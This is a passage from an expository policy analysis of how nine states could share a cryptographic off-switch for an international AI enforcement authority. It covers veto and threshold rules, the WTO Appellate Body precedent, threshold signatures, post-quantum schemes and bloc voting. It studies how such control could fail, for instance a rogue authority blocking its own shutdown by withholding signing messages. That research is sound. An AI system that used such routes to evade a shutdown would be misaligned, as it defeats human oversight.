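How often a shared system stops depends greatly on this choice. Suppose each of the nine states has a 2 per cent chance of refusing any monthly renewal, independently of the others. If every state must sign, the system stops in about one month out of six, and the chance of at least one stop in a year is 89 per cent. If stopping it takes five refusals, the chance of a stop in any month is below one in a million. That last figure is far too optimistic, because real governments influence one another, but the example shows how quickly small doubts add up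 under unanimity. A system that stops that often will be useless, and the states will have little reason to keep sharing it. Better evidence about whether the system is working properly would prevent some refusals without weakening any state's veto.

Aarne and Petrie also set out a case for accepting the veto. Advanced AI could affect everyone and might threaten humanity's existence, so perhaps nobody should develop it without the consent of all the major parties. On that view, the system is meant to halt when one party refuses. They think the veto would be most practical if governments could separate research chips from those that run existing models, and apply it only to research.

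That argument is about AI development. It applies to an enforcer only if research chips stop whenever the authority does. Otherwise, states that never consented to a dangerous project lose their protection against it.

### The WTO's Appellate Body

One international body has already stopped working because a single government refused to renew it. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) heard appeals in trade disputes between governments. It had seven members, three of whom sat on each case, and governments could replace a departing member only by consensus, as Japan's trade ministry (METI) explains in *Issues Concerning the WTO Appellate Body*. Consensus at the WTO means that no government present at the meeting objects.

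The United States objected and, according to CSIS's *The World Trade Organization*, complained of judicial activism and threats to its sovereignty. From June 2017 the Appellate Body members' terms ran out one after another. Two of the last three terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving one member when a case needed three. Governments let former members finish some appeals they had already heard, and the last reports came out in June 2020. By then the WTO had moved the Appellate Body's staff to other divisions, according to Stewart (2020) in *WTO Dispute Settlement*. The last member had left by December 2020.

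The United States disabled the Appellate Body by objecting to new appointments until its members' terms ran out, and no government had to propose abolishing the body or win a vote against it. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, made the 102nd proposal to fill the vacancies, and the United States again declined, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

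The United States says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments had never accepted, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), it argued that dispute settlement "was never intended to make new rules". If that is right, the veto worked as an off-switch, stopping a body that had exceeded its mandate when other governments would not. In the view of the 132 members, one government has deprived everyone else of a court they want back. Under the consensus rule, a refusal has the same effect whether it is justified or selfish.

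The stoppage also helps governments that lose cases. A losing government can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and the ruling against it isn't binding while the appeal is pending. The United States did this in February 2026 in a dispute over its own tax credits, at the same meeting where it blocked appointments to the body for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). A state that switched off the AI authority to protect a violator at home would benefit in much the same way.

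In March 2020, sixteen other members got around the blockage by setting up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*. They recreated an appeals process among themselves using a provision in the WTO's dispute rules that lets governments agree on arbitration. In May 2026, Nation News' *Barbados joins temporary mechanism designed to resolve trade disputes* reported that Barbados had become the sixtieth WTO member to take part. A statement by the participants' ministers, the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), lists China, the European Union and Japan as participants, but not the United States. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay out of action for years and describe the arrangement as a stopgap among willing members.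 It does not apply to disputes with governments that have not joined.

The participants could rebuild an appeals court because a court needs only people, rules and consent. But if every renewal took nine signatures, eight of the nine states could not restart the authority's machines on their own. The machines would stay off until the ninth state signed or somebody replaced the keys, and if the keys were easy to replace, refusing to sign would no longer give the intended protection. The founders could, however, write a substitute into the treaty, such as having human inspectors take over the most urgent monitoring whenever the machines are off.

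The Appellate Body also declined slowly, losing its quorum two and a half years after the first expiry in June 2017, because its members' terms ended on different dates. The permissions for the authority's five data centres could likewise expire a week or two apart. A refusal to renew them would shut down one centre at a time, giving the governments time to settle their dispute but also giving a rogue authority time to respond.

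## Splitting one key among many states

Stop orders and running permissions both need signatures that no single government can make. The founders could give each of the nine states its own key and have the machines count signatures, or they could create one key and split it so that any six states can sign together and the machines receive a single ordinary signature. With a split key, each chip stores only one public key, and the membership can change without changing the chips. But the mathematics is more complicated, and each part of it assumes that no more than a certain number of states are dishonest.

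### Shamir's secret sharing

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Nine states with a threshold of six would need 126 padlocks, and each state would hold 56 keys.

Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of locks. It takes three points to determine a parabola, because infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. To require three key-holders to cooperate, a *dealer* draws a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each holder one other point on it.

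Suppose five states share the secret 13, and any three should be able to recover it. The dealer picks two random numbers, 10 and 2, and forms the curve 13 + 10x + 2x². All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Real systems replace 17 with a prime of more than seventy digits.

| State (x) | 13 + 10x + 2x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|
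| 1 | 25 | 8 |
| 2 | 41 | 7 |
| 3 | 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 85 | 0 |
| 5 | 113 | 11 |

To recover the secret, three states multiply their shares by weights and add the results. To find its weight, a state divides each of the other two states' numbers by that number minus its own, then multiplies the two results. For state 1, that is 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3. States 2 and 3 get −3 and 1. The secret is therefore 3 × 8 − 3 × 7 + 1 × 10 = 13. The weights depend only on which states take part, so they can be public.

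States 1 and 2 cannot do this alone. They know that 3 × 8 − 3 × 7 = 3, so the secret must be 3 plus state 3's share. But that share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each gives a different secret. If the share were 14, the secret would be 0 and the curve would be 4x + 4x², which also passes through both of their points. For each possible secret, exactly one curve passes through both points, and all seventeen secrets are equally likely because the dealer chose the coefficients at random. A faster computer would not help, because the two shares contain no information about the secret.

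### Removing the dealer

The dealer knows the whole secret. If the authority's engineers dealt the shares, they could keep a copy of the key and sign whatever they liked. With *distributed key generation*, the states create the key themselves and nobody ever holds all of it:

1. Each state secretly picks a random number and draws its own random curve that crosses the axis at that number.
2. It privately sends every other state one point on its curve.
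3. Each state adds up the points it has received, together with its own. The total is its share of the joint key.

Adding the five curves gives a new curve that crosses the axis at the sum of the five secret numbers. If the states picked 6, 1, 12, 3 and 8, the key is 30, or 13 modulo 17. No state can calculate the key without the shares of two others.

One honest state's random number is enough to make the sum unpredictable, as long as no other state can change its number after learning something about the others. Good protocols therefore make all the states commit to their numbers before any of them reveals anything.

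### Catching false shares

Suppose state 2 sabotages the recovery by submitting 6 instead of 7. The three states then calculate 24 − 18 + 10 = 16, which is wrong, and the result doesn't show who lied. A dishonest dealer could cause the same problem by handing out points that are not all on one curve.

*Verifiable secret sharing* lets everyone check the shares. In a method that Paul Feldman published in 1987, the dealer disguises each number in the formula by raising a fixed base to the power of that number, modulo a second prime, and publishes the results. With base 8 and prime 103, the numbers 13, 10 and 2 become 30, 93 and 64.

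State 1's share should be 13 + 10 + 2, which is 8 modulo 17. Multiplying powers of the same base adds their exponents, so 30 × 93 × 64 should equal 8⁸ modulo 103. Both come to 61. If the dealer had sent state 1 a 9, the state would have got 8⁹ = 76 instead of 61 and could have complained. The same kind of check exposes state 2's false 6 when the states pool their shares.

In this small example, anyone could undo the disguise by trying all seventeen powers. With very large numbers, this problem (the *discrete logarithm*) is too hard for ordinary computers, as far as is publicly known, but the secrecy now depends on it staying hard. Torben Pedersen's 1991 method mixes a second random number into every published value, so nobody can learn anything about the secret from them, however much computing power they have. However, a dealer who could solve discrete logarithms could get false shares past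 the check. The choice between the methods matters less for a signature key, because the public key is already a disguised copy of the private one.

### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir imagined a company whose executives each carry a share on a magnetic card. The company's signing device reads three cards, reconstructs the key, signs a cheque and destroys the key. Whoever controls the device while it holds the key can copy the key and from then on sign without the executives. States that distrust one another would have trouble agreeing on who should build such a device.

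A *threshold signature* removes that moment. Many such schemes build on the Schnorr signature. If the private key is 13, the public key is 8¹³ = 30. To sign an order, the signer picks a random one-time number, called a *nonce*, and publishes its disguised version. A public formula turns the order, the disguised nonce and the public key into a number called the *challenge*. The signer multiplies the challenge by the private key and adds the nonce to get the reply. Anyone can check the reply against the public values, but the nonce hides the private key.

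Since the reply involves only addition and multiplication, several states can calculate it in pieces. Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 sign an order and the challenge is 4:

| State | Share | Weight | Nonce | Nonce + 4 × weight × share | Reply (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 101 | 16 |
| 2 | 7 | −3 | 2 | −82 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 44 | 10 |

The replies add up to 29, or 12 modulo 17. A machine that has only the public key, 30, checks this by calculating 8¹² modulo 103, which is 81. It then multiplies the disguised sum of the nonces, 8¹¹ = 23, by 30⁴ and also gets 81. The results match, so the signature is valid, and nobody calculated the private key, 13, to produce it.

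Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a secure version of this idea:

1. Each participating state generates two nonces and sends their disguised versions to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends every participant the order and the full list of disguised nonces.
3. Each state checks the order, confirms that its own values are on the list, calculates its reply, sends it and deletes its nonces.
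4. The coordinator adds up the replies, checks the result against the joint public key and publishes the signature.

The second nonce ties each reply to one order and one group of signers. Without it, an attacker could run several signing sessions at once and combine the replies into a signature on an order that nobody approved. A state must never use a nonce twice, because anyone who sees both replies can subtract one from the other and solve for the state's share.

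FROST prevents forgery as long as fewer than the threshold number of states are corrupt, but it does not guarantee that honest states can finish a signature. If one of six participants sends a faulty reply or none at all, the attempt fails. The coordinator can identify who sent a faulty reply, but it needs a deadline to detect a missing one. With three saboteurs among nine states, the six honest states could exclude all three after at most three failed attempts.

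The coordinator holds no secrets, but it can fail to pass messages on. An authority that coordinated its own shutdown could block it by withholding those messages. Any state should therefore be able to coordinate, and FROST can also run without a single coordinator.

*tBLS* (Bacho, Boldyreva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that may suit governments better. Each state produces its part of the signature alone, in one message and without nonces, so six states could sign on six different days. Anyone can check each part as it arrives. But the specification assumes that fewer than half the holders are corrupt, and it sets the threshold at one more than the number of corrupt holders it tolerates. For nine states, that allows a threshold of five at most, so a six-of-nine rule would need a separate analysis.

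Both specifications leave key generation to a separate protocol, which the founders would also have to choose. They would also have to check which definition of "secure" a scheme meets. *An Extended Hierarchy of Security Notions for Threshold Signature Schemes* (Cremers, Peltonen and Zhao, 2024) shows that schemes with similar names give different guarantees. Suppose six signatures are required and one state is corrupt. Under the weakest definition in the paper, a scheme can count as secure even if the corrupt state can complete an order that only one honest state has approved. The next level requires five honest approvals, as most governments would assume.

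### Refreshing the shares

A spy service that steals one share every few years will eventually have enough to reconstruct the key. *Proactive secret sharing* prevents this by periodically changing all the shares while the key stays the same. Shamir had already pointed out that the dealer can change the shares just by choosing a new curve through the same secret.

The states can refresh their shares without a dealer by adding a random curve that equals 0 at x = 0. Adding 2x + x² to the earlier curve changes the five shares from 8, 7, 10, 0 and 11 to 11, 15, 8, 7 and 12. The first three new shares still give the key, since 3 × 11 − 3 × 15 + 8 = −4, which is 13 modulo 17. A thief who combines the old shares of states 1 and 2 with the new share of state 3 gets 11, which is the wrong key.

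In practice every state would contribute such a curve, and Feldman's method would let the others check that it crosses at zero. The public key doesn't change, so nobody has to update the machines.

Refreshing protects the key only if at least four of the nine states delete their old shares, because any six that secretly kept theirs could still sign with them. For the same reason, a refresh can't reliably expel a member if enough of its allies have also kept their old shares. A state that is offline during a refresh is left with a useless share, and the others must help it obtain a new one.

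Each method removes one weakness but rests on assumptions of its own, given here for a six-of-nine key:

| Method | Weakness it removes | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Shamir's sharing | One holder has the whole key | The dealer is honest, and nobody submits a false share |
| Distributed key generation | The dealer knows the key | At most five states are dishonest, and the states can catch inconsistent shares |
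| Verifiable sharing | A false share ruins the result unnoticed | At least six states submit true shares |
| Threshold signature | Signing exposes the key | At most five signers are corrupt; to finish, all six participants must follow the protocol |
| Proactive refreshing | A thief collects shares over the years | At most five states are corrupt in any one period, and at least four delete their old shares |

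Shamir recommended a threshold just above half the shares. If any five of nine shares can recover the key, the states can lose any four and still recover it, while a thief with any four learns nothing about it. A higher threshold protects better against theft, but it takes fewer lost shares to make the key unusable.

### Weights and regions

The founders may not want all states to count equally. Shamir's solution was to give some holders more than one share. In his example, a company's president has three shares, each vice-president has two and every other executive has one, and signing a cheque takes three. The president can sign alone, and a vice-president needs one partner. If two large states held two shares each and seven others held one each, a threshold of six would let the two large states act with any two others, or any six of the small states act without either large one.

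Some rules cannot be written as weights. Suppose the nine states belong to three regions, A, B and C, with three states each, and an order needs five states including at least one from each region. Now compare these two groups, which both qualify:

- A1, A2, B1, B2 and C1
- A1, A2, B3, C2 and C3

If C1 and B3 change places, the first group has no member from region C and the second has none from region B, so neither qualifies. But the swap leaves the two groups' combined weight unchanged, so they cannot both have reached the threshold before and both fall short afterwards, which means no set of weights can produce this rule.

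Cryptographers call the full list of groups that may act an *access structure*. The regional rule is easy to build by splitting the key twice:

1. Write the key as the sum of two random-looking numbers, for example 13 = 6 + 7.
2. Share the 6 among all nine states with a threshold of five.
3. Split the 7 into three numbers that add up to it modulo 17, such as 2, 9 and 13, and give one to every state in each region.

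Any five states can recover both numbers if they include at least one state from each of the three regions. A group of fewer than five can't recover the first number, and a group with no state from one of the regions is missing part of the second. Of the 126 possible groups of five, 108 include all three regions.

The regional rule makes an order easier to block. Under plain five-of-nine, blocking an order takes five refusals, but under the regional rule the three states of one region can block it by refusing. The rule is also fragile because all three states in a region hold the same number. If one of them leaks it, other groups of states can act without that region from then on, and the signature will not show that the region took no part.

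### When the public key outlives its mathematics

Shamir's sharing would remain secure against large quantum computers, because every possible secret is equally likely to an attacker with too few shares, however much computing power they have. But the usual threshold signatures rely on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large enough quantum computer could solve to work out the private key from the public one. The public key is in every chip, so the attacker would not need to steal any shares.

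An enemy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. A forged order, however, harms only machines that still accept the old key, so the signature scheme has to stay secure for as long as those machines run. If engineers fix a public key permanently in a chip in 2027 and the chip runs until 2037, the scheme has to stay secure until 2037.

FROST and tBLS both rely on elliptic curves, which may be weaker than cryptographers thought, even against attackers without quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to look for several methods it does not approve, including most elliptic curves and the pairings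 used in tBLS.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed. Four of the five options that Connolly and colleagues specify for FROST use curves of about that size. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified the larger curve, so its current list can be explained without a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an omitted algorithm is not necessarily insecure. The public evidence does not settle the dispute, but the founders could avoid these curves anyway, since chips that last for years have to withstand quantum computers.

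### Threshold signatures that resist quantum computers

The main replacement is ML-DSA, a signature standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its security rests on *lattices*, regular grids of points in a thousand or more dimensions, where certain points are very hard to find. Splitting an ML-DSA key is harder than splitting a Schnorr key. A valid ML-DSA signature must consist of small numbers, while Shamir's shares and weights are usually large. The signer also has to discard any attempt that would reveal something about the key and try again, and a group must do this without its members learning one another's shares.

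In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandao and Peralta (2026) asked researchers to submit methods for splitting cryptographic work among several parties. NIST lists sixty entries from three rounds of previews, the last ending on 13 October 2026. Three of the entries, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, are threshold versions of ML-DSA. Others use different lattice schemes, hash functions or other mathematics.

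The teams are next due to submit full specifications with working code, but in late November NIST had not confirmed the deadlines. After a period of public analysis, NIST plans to write a report on the submissions, and that report may recommend further work. The call does not itself produce a standard, so founders who wanted a standard post-quantum threshold signature could wait years.

Recent attacks are a reason to be cautious about new schemes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found by AI, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A threshold version of HAWK, called Kettle, is among NIST's sixty entries.

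Then, on 30 November, Anthropic published an attack on the structured lattices behind ML-DSA. Before seeing the paper, Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the underlying problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, though the attack seemed impractical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, reported in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack currently needs far more computation than the best earlier attacks on ML-DSA, which were already infeasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-DSA.

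A structured lattice is made of blocks, and its security depends on the size and number of those blocks. The computation needed for the new attack grows surprisingly slowly with block size but very quickly with the number of blocks. ML-DSA keeps the block size fixed at 256 and becomes stronger by adding blocks, so the attack does not directly undermine its higher security levels. CIRG nevertheless expects someone to improve the attack soon. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them.

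NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it was still confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. CIRG also advised against delay, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far less effort. It recommended using the highest practical security level, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace.

That last piece of advice is awkward to follow for an off-switch. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) treats the ability to replace algorithms in hardware and software as a goal in itself, but whoever can replace the public key in a chip can also take the switch away from the states. The founders could instead store two public keys from the start, one based on lattices and one on hash functions, and have the chip require a valid signature under each. A forger would then have to break both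 schemes, whereas breaking the weaker one would be enough if the chip accepted either signature.

The data centres can use a simpler solution, nine separate post-quantum keys. This needs no new threshold scheme, because the machines only have to count ordinary signatures. At ML-DSA's highest security level, a public key takes 2,592 bytes and a signature 4,627, both small enough for a server to handle easily. The states could even use different schemes. If five used ML-DSA and four used SLH-DSA, a NIST standard based on hash functions, an attacker who broke either scheme would still be at least one signature short of the six required.

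Counting signatures also reveals which states signed, while a threshold signature usually hides this. The record helps hold governments responsible, but a rogue authority could use it to identify states to punish. With counting, every machine also needs a new list of keys whenever a state leaves or replaces its key. Counting seems better for the five data centres, which the states can reach, but a single joint key is more attractive for chips scattered around the world, once a trustworthy post-quantum scheme exists.

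### Willing signers and obedient machines

A signature proves that enough key shares were used to make it. It doesn't show whether six governments decided lawfully or six corrupt officials colluded, because the calculation is the same in both cases. A treaty could define a proper decision, but a machine cannot use arithmetic to check whether a decision met that definition.

Mathematics cannot make governments sign, either. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (Desmedt and Slinko, 2019) treats secret sharing as a power-sharing agreement in which holders may rightly refuse to act. In its model, everyone benefits once enough holders take part, but only those who take part bear the burdens, such as lost time or blame. Suppose each of the nine states values a shutdown at 10 and loses 3 by signing. If exactly five others sign, a sixth state gains 7 by joining them. If nobody else signs, a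 lone signer loses 3 and achieves nothing. Six signatures and no signatures are therefore both stable outcomes, even though all nine states want the shutdown. Governments would need to promise one another in advance to sign, and to trust those promises.

Finally, anyone who can replace the circuit or program that checks signatures can keep the machine running despite a validly signed order, no matter how well the states have split the key.

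## Choosing the threshold when states vote in blocs

The authority's machines would count each of the nine keys separately, even if some of the governments holding them always voted together. Allies coordinate, and small states often follow a large one they depend on for trade or protection. A *bloc* is a group of key-holders that reliably acts as one. If three of the nine states form a bloc, a single decision supplies or withholds three signatures.

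### The largest bloc a threshold can withstand

Suppose the largest bloc holds b of the n keys, and a shutdown takes m signatures. The bloc cannot trigger a shutdown alone if m is greater than b. It cannot prevent one if the other n − b states have enough keys without it, so m must be at most n − b. The founders want both:

b < m ≤ n − b

Some threshold satisfies this only if b is less than half of n. For nine states:

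| Keys in the largest bloc (b) | Thresholds that meet both conditions (m) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 8 |
| 2 | 3 to 7 |
| 3 | 4, 5 or 6 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 or more | None |

A bloc of five can trigger any shutdown that takes five keys or fewer and block any that takes five or more.

The two conditions may involve different blocs. For example, a violator might be able to count on only two states, while a rogue authority could win over four by handing out chip licences. The threshold would then have to be more than two and at most five.

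The founders would have to guess these numbers, and an election or a trade deal could change them later. This is an argument for a threshold of five, the only one that still works if a bloc grows to four.

Lost keys narrow the range further. Suppose s states outside the bloc have lost their keys or gone offline. Under a stop order, only n − b − s states can act without the bloc, so m can't exceed that number. Under a running permission, the silent states count as refusing. The number of refusals that ends the permission must therefore be greater than b + s, or the bloc could end it alone. With a bloc of three among the nine states, the workable thresholds are:

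| Lost keys outside the bloc | Stop order: signatures to require | Running permission: refusals to require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 5 or 6 | 4, 5 or 6 |
| 1 | 4 or 5 | 5 or 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | None | None |

In both cases, no threshold works once 2b + s reaches n. A threshold of five can tolerate one lost key under either form. A threshold of four can tolerate two under a stop order but none under a running permission, while a threshold of six can tolerate none under a stop order and two under a running permission.

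### How blocs change the odds

A threshold can meet both conditions and still fail because too few states sign. Suppose each key-holder joins a justified shutdown with probability 0.8 and an unjustified one with probability 0.1. These probabilities are illustrative, since no government has used such a key.

If nine states decide independently and each signs a justified order with probability 0.8, the chance that exactly j of them sign is C(9, j) × 0.8ʲ × 0.2⁹⁻ʲ, where C(9, j) is the number of ways to pick j states out of nine. With a threshold of five, the order fails when four or fewer sign, and the chances for j from 0 to 4 add up to 2.0 per cent. If each state signs an unjustified order with probability 0.1, the same calculation gives a 0.09 per cent chance that five or more sign.

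Now suppose the states form three blocs of three, and each bloc makes one decision with the same probabilities. Five signatures take two blocs. A justified order fails if at most one bloc joins:

0.2³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 10.4 per cent

An unjustified order succeeds if at least two join:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent

Bloc voting makes failures about five times as likely and wrongful shutdowns about thirty times as likely, because it removes the chance that one government's mistake will cancel out another's.

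In the next table, the first figure in each cell is the chance that a justified shutdown fails, and the second is the chance that an unjustified one succeeds:

| Threshold | Nine independent states | One bloc of three and six independent states | Three blocs of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% / 0.8% | 2.0% / 4.8% | 10.4% / 2.8% |
| 5 | 2.0% / 0.09% | 7.0% / 1.1% | 10.4% / 2.8% |
| 6 | 8.6% / 0.006% | 16.1% / 0.2% | 10.4% / 2.8% |

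If nine states vote in three solid blocs of three, thresholds of four, five and six all have the same effect, because each requires the support of two blocs. Negotiators could argue for months over these thresholds without changing anything. They would do better to admit states that are unlikely to vote together.

Small chances also accumulate over repeated votes. If somebody proposed an unjustified shutdown once a year for twenty years, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 2 per cent if states voted independently and 43 per cent if they voted in three blocs. Secret collusion, or a forged report that misled several governments at once, would also raise the odds, even without an open alliance.

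### Votes and power

A state's share of the keys can be a poor guide to its influence. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, measures influence with the *Banzhaf index*. A voter is *critical* to a winning group if the group would lose without it. A voter's index is the number of winning groups to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all voters.

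With nine separate states and a threshold of five, a state is critical when exactly four of the other eight have signed. That happens in 70 of the 256 possible combinations of the others. The count is the same for every state, so each has a ninth of the power. Blocs change the shares:

| Arrangement (threshold of five) | Each bloc's share of the keys | Each bloc's share of the power | Each independent state's share of the power |
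|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate states | – | – | 11.1% |
| One bloc of three | 33.3% | 45.5% | 9.1% |
| Two blocs of three | 33.3% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| One bloc of four | 44.4% | 75% | 5% |
| One bloc of five | 55.6% | 100% | 0% |

When five states vote together, the other four still hold valid keys but cannot affect the result. A bloc of four has three quarters of the voting power, although it cannot trigger or prevent a shutdown by itself.

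A second bloc of three helps the states that stay independent, since each bloc now needs their support against the other. Petróczy cites a study by Dennis Leech and Robert Leech that found a similar effect at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). If the members of the European Union voted there as a bloc, the United States would lose power and smaller countries would gain influence relative to it.

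Small changes in weights can have odd results. Petróczy mentions Luxembourg, which once had a vote in the Council of what became the European Union but no influence. The six founding members of the European Economic Community had 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and a law proposed by the European Commission needed 12. Luxembourg's one vote would have mattered only if the other members' votes in favour had totalled exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

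The index treats every combination of voters as equally likely, as if each government tossed a coin. It is useful for finding states with no power, but it cannot predict how often a friendly government will help.

### Vetoes for the major powers

Powerful states may reject any threshold that lets the others outvote them. Aarne and Petrie expect this for the rules built into AI chips. They argue that if a major state cannot block new rules alone, the others could combine to pass a rule that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly in that state, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Major states would therefore bargain for enough votes to block any change alone, which would give each of them a veto in practice.

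Blocking a k-of-n decision takes n − k + 1 votes, so a state needs four votes for a veto under a six-of-nine rule. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few.

One argument for requiring a supermajority rather than unanimity is that it could overrule a single state and so prevent that state from becoming dominant. Governments might accept this rule if they did not know which of them would be outvoted. If every approver has a veto, the rules can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept, and agreement takes longer as the group grows. Small states could have a stake in the system by sharing one approver's seat as a bloc.

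Two large states could also get vetoes by holding extra keys. Suppose the United States and China hold four keys each and the rest of the world holds the ninth. With a threshold of six, both must sign, and the ninth key, like Luxembourg's vote, never affects the outcome. With a threshold of five, any two of the three holders are enough, so the ninth key carries as much power as either superpower's four. Changing the threshold by one can therefore shift a great deal of influence, even though the treaty's list of votes stays the same.

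Aarne and Petrie discuss changes to rules. A veto over new rules protects a state from being singled out, but a veto over shutdown also protects the authority. If two powers each had a veto over shutdown, a rogue authority would need only one of them to use it. If each power had the illustrative 0.8 probability of supporting a justified shutdown, the shutdown would fail at least 36 per cent of the time. With five veto-holders, it would fail at least 67 per cent of the time.

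A major power could reply that it needs this veto too. It would have given up some of its freedom to develop AI on the understanding that the authority would restrain its rivals, and those rivals might later find enough partners to switch the authority off. Requiring more signatures would address this serious worry with smaller drawbacks than a veto. With a threshold of six, for example, the rivals would need a coalition of six states. The founders could still give major powers a veto over new rules.

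### Letting a minority switch the system off

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would concentrate most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few facilities under an international organisation and give member states collective off-switches for the machines. About 30 per cent of members, acting together, could use a switch, though the proposal allows for a higher threshold, possibly above half. The low threshold is meant to stop any coalition from shielding a dangerous project by refusing to act, while still preventing a handful of states from abusing the switch.

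Thirty per cent of nine is 2.7, so a shutdown would take three keys. Shielding a project would then take seven refusals, which is very hard to arrange. Under the same probabilities as before, a justified shutdown would fail only 0.03 per cent of the time if the nine states voted independently, and 0.8 per cent of the time if they voted in three blocs of three.

Voting in blocs greatly weakens the protection against abuse. An unjustified shutdown would succeed 5.3 per cent of the time if states voted independently, but 27 per cent of the time if they voted in three blocs, because any bloc of three states could order the shutdown alone.

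More members would not necessarily help. If ninety states held keys, the threshold would be twenty-seven, the number of countries in the European Union.

How much this matters depends on what the switch stops. Under the Multi-Sovereign strategy, it would halt the facilities where most advanced AI work is done, so a wrongful shutdown would mainly cause delay. The nine-state authority polices projects that run on other people's chips. If those chips keep working when the authority stops, a wrongful shutdown lets violators carry on, so a threshold of three is too low.

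The founders could still let a minority of states order a short pause. Three keys might pause the authority's most dangerous systems for three days, while a longer shutdown might require five keys. A three-day pause would give a violator little time to exploit it, but would let worried governments examine the evidence and gather more signatures. The treaty would have to limit how often the same states could order a pause, or a bloc could keep the systems off permanently by ordering one pause after another.

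### Counting states and people in the European Union

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member governments vote on laws, uses two thresholds. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, a law usually needs the support of 55 per cent of the members, or 15 of 27, and those members must represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Thirteen states can therefore block a law whatever their population. A smaller group can block one if it includes at least four states and represents more than 35 per cent of the population.

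The four-state minimum exists to stop a few large members from blocking everything, as Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) explain. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35 per cent of the population, but a law still passes if only those three vote against it.

The nine states could adopt a similar safeguard if they gave larger members more keys. The machines would accept a shutdown order from a weighted majority, or from any six states whatever their weights. Blocking a shutdown would then take at least four governments. Engineers could build this with two split keys, one shared by weight and one shared equally, and program the machines to accept a signature made with either. The six-state rule makes wrongful shutdowns easier, because six small states could switch the systems off against the wishes of all the large ones.

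The EU also raises the threshold from 55 to 72 per cent of members, or 20 of 27, when a proposal does not come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief. The nine states could likewise require five keys for a shutdown that an independent inspector had recommended and six for one that governments proposed themselves. The machines could check the inspector's signature along with the others. A good inspector's recommendation would be some evidence that the shutdown was justified, though the inspector would become an obvious target for pressure from both sides.

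An abstention in the Council counts as a vote against, just as a missing signature does under a stop order.

### The American veto at the IMF

The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble. Each of its 191 members has votes that depend largely on its *quota*. The quota is based partly on the size of the member's economy and also determines how much it pays in. Most decisions by the Board of Governors need half the votes, but some important ones need 85 per cent. The United States has 16.49 per cent, so it can block these by itself. European members can also block them if they vote together, according to Boston University (2025).

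The Banzhaf index is a poor measure of a state's power to block decisions alone. Petróczy calculates that the United States has 23.26 per cent of the power at a 50 per cent threshold, well above its share of the votes, but only 2.91 per cent at 85 per cent. Japan, China and Germany have the same share at 85 per cent, though only the United States can block a decision alone. The few groups that reach 85 per cent usually do so narrowly and cannot lose any of their large members, so the index gives those members almost equal shares. A high threshold mainly reduces the chance that the members can act at all.

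Petróczy finds that a threshold of 58 or 60 per cent would bring voting power closest to vote shares, but only about a quarter of all possible groups could pass a decision at 58 per cent, and about a fifth at 60. Among the nine states, the share of possible groups that can order a shutdown also falls as the threshold rises, from half at five to a quarter at six and 9 per cent at seven.

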